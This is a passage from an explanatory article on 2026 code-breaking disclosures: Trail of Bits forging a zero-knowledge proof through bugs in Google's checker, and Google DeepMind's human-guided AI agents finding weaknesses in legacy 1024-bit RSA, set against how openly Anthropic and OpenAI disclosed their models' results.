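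The proof also had a flaw. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a "proof" of a better result. Bischoff reports that the faulty system would even certify a circuit with none of an essential type of operation, though no such circuit could work. For about two weeks, anyone who trusted the published proof was relying on software that could certify false claims. Google then fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims survived.

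Google's algorithm did not stay secret for long either, and Bischoff considers the attempt a failure for that reason. Craig Gidney, a researcher in quantum computing, argued that announcing a hidden solution had drawn more attention to the problem than publishing the solution would have. Even when a proof hides every detail of a method, competitors can learn from it that the problem is worth attacking.

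For the December discoveries, a public challenge would probably be simpler and more convincing than a zero-knowledge proof, if the attack also works on smaller keys. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when nobody can yet run the attack, as in Google's case.

### What Google DeepMind disclosed about RSA

Google had been more forthcoming about another code-breaking result in November. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many 1024-bit RSA keys at once, which means recovering the secret numbers behind them.

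The public therefore learned which algorithm was affected, at what key size, and how. Defenders could look for old 1024-bit keys and replace them without having to interpret an intelligence agency's wording.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts had for many years been telling people to abandon 1024-bit RSA, so naming it put relatively few up-to-date systems at risk, whereas 256-bit elliptic curves are widely used. Google had also been secretive in March, when its research concerned those same curves. But Google disclosed that human experts had guided its agents. Anthropic and OpenAI could have been equally clear about how much their models did alone, and this probably would not have helped anyone break a code.
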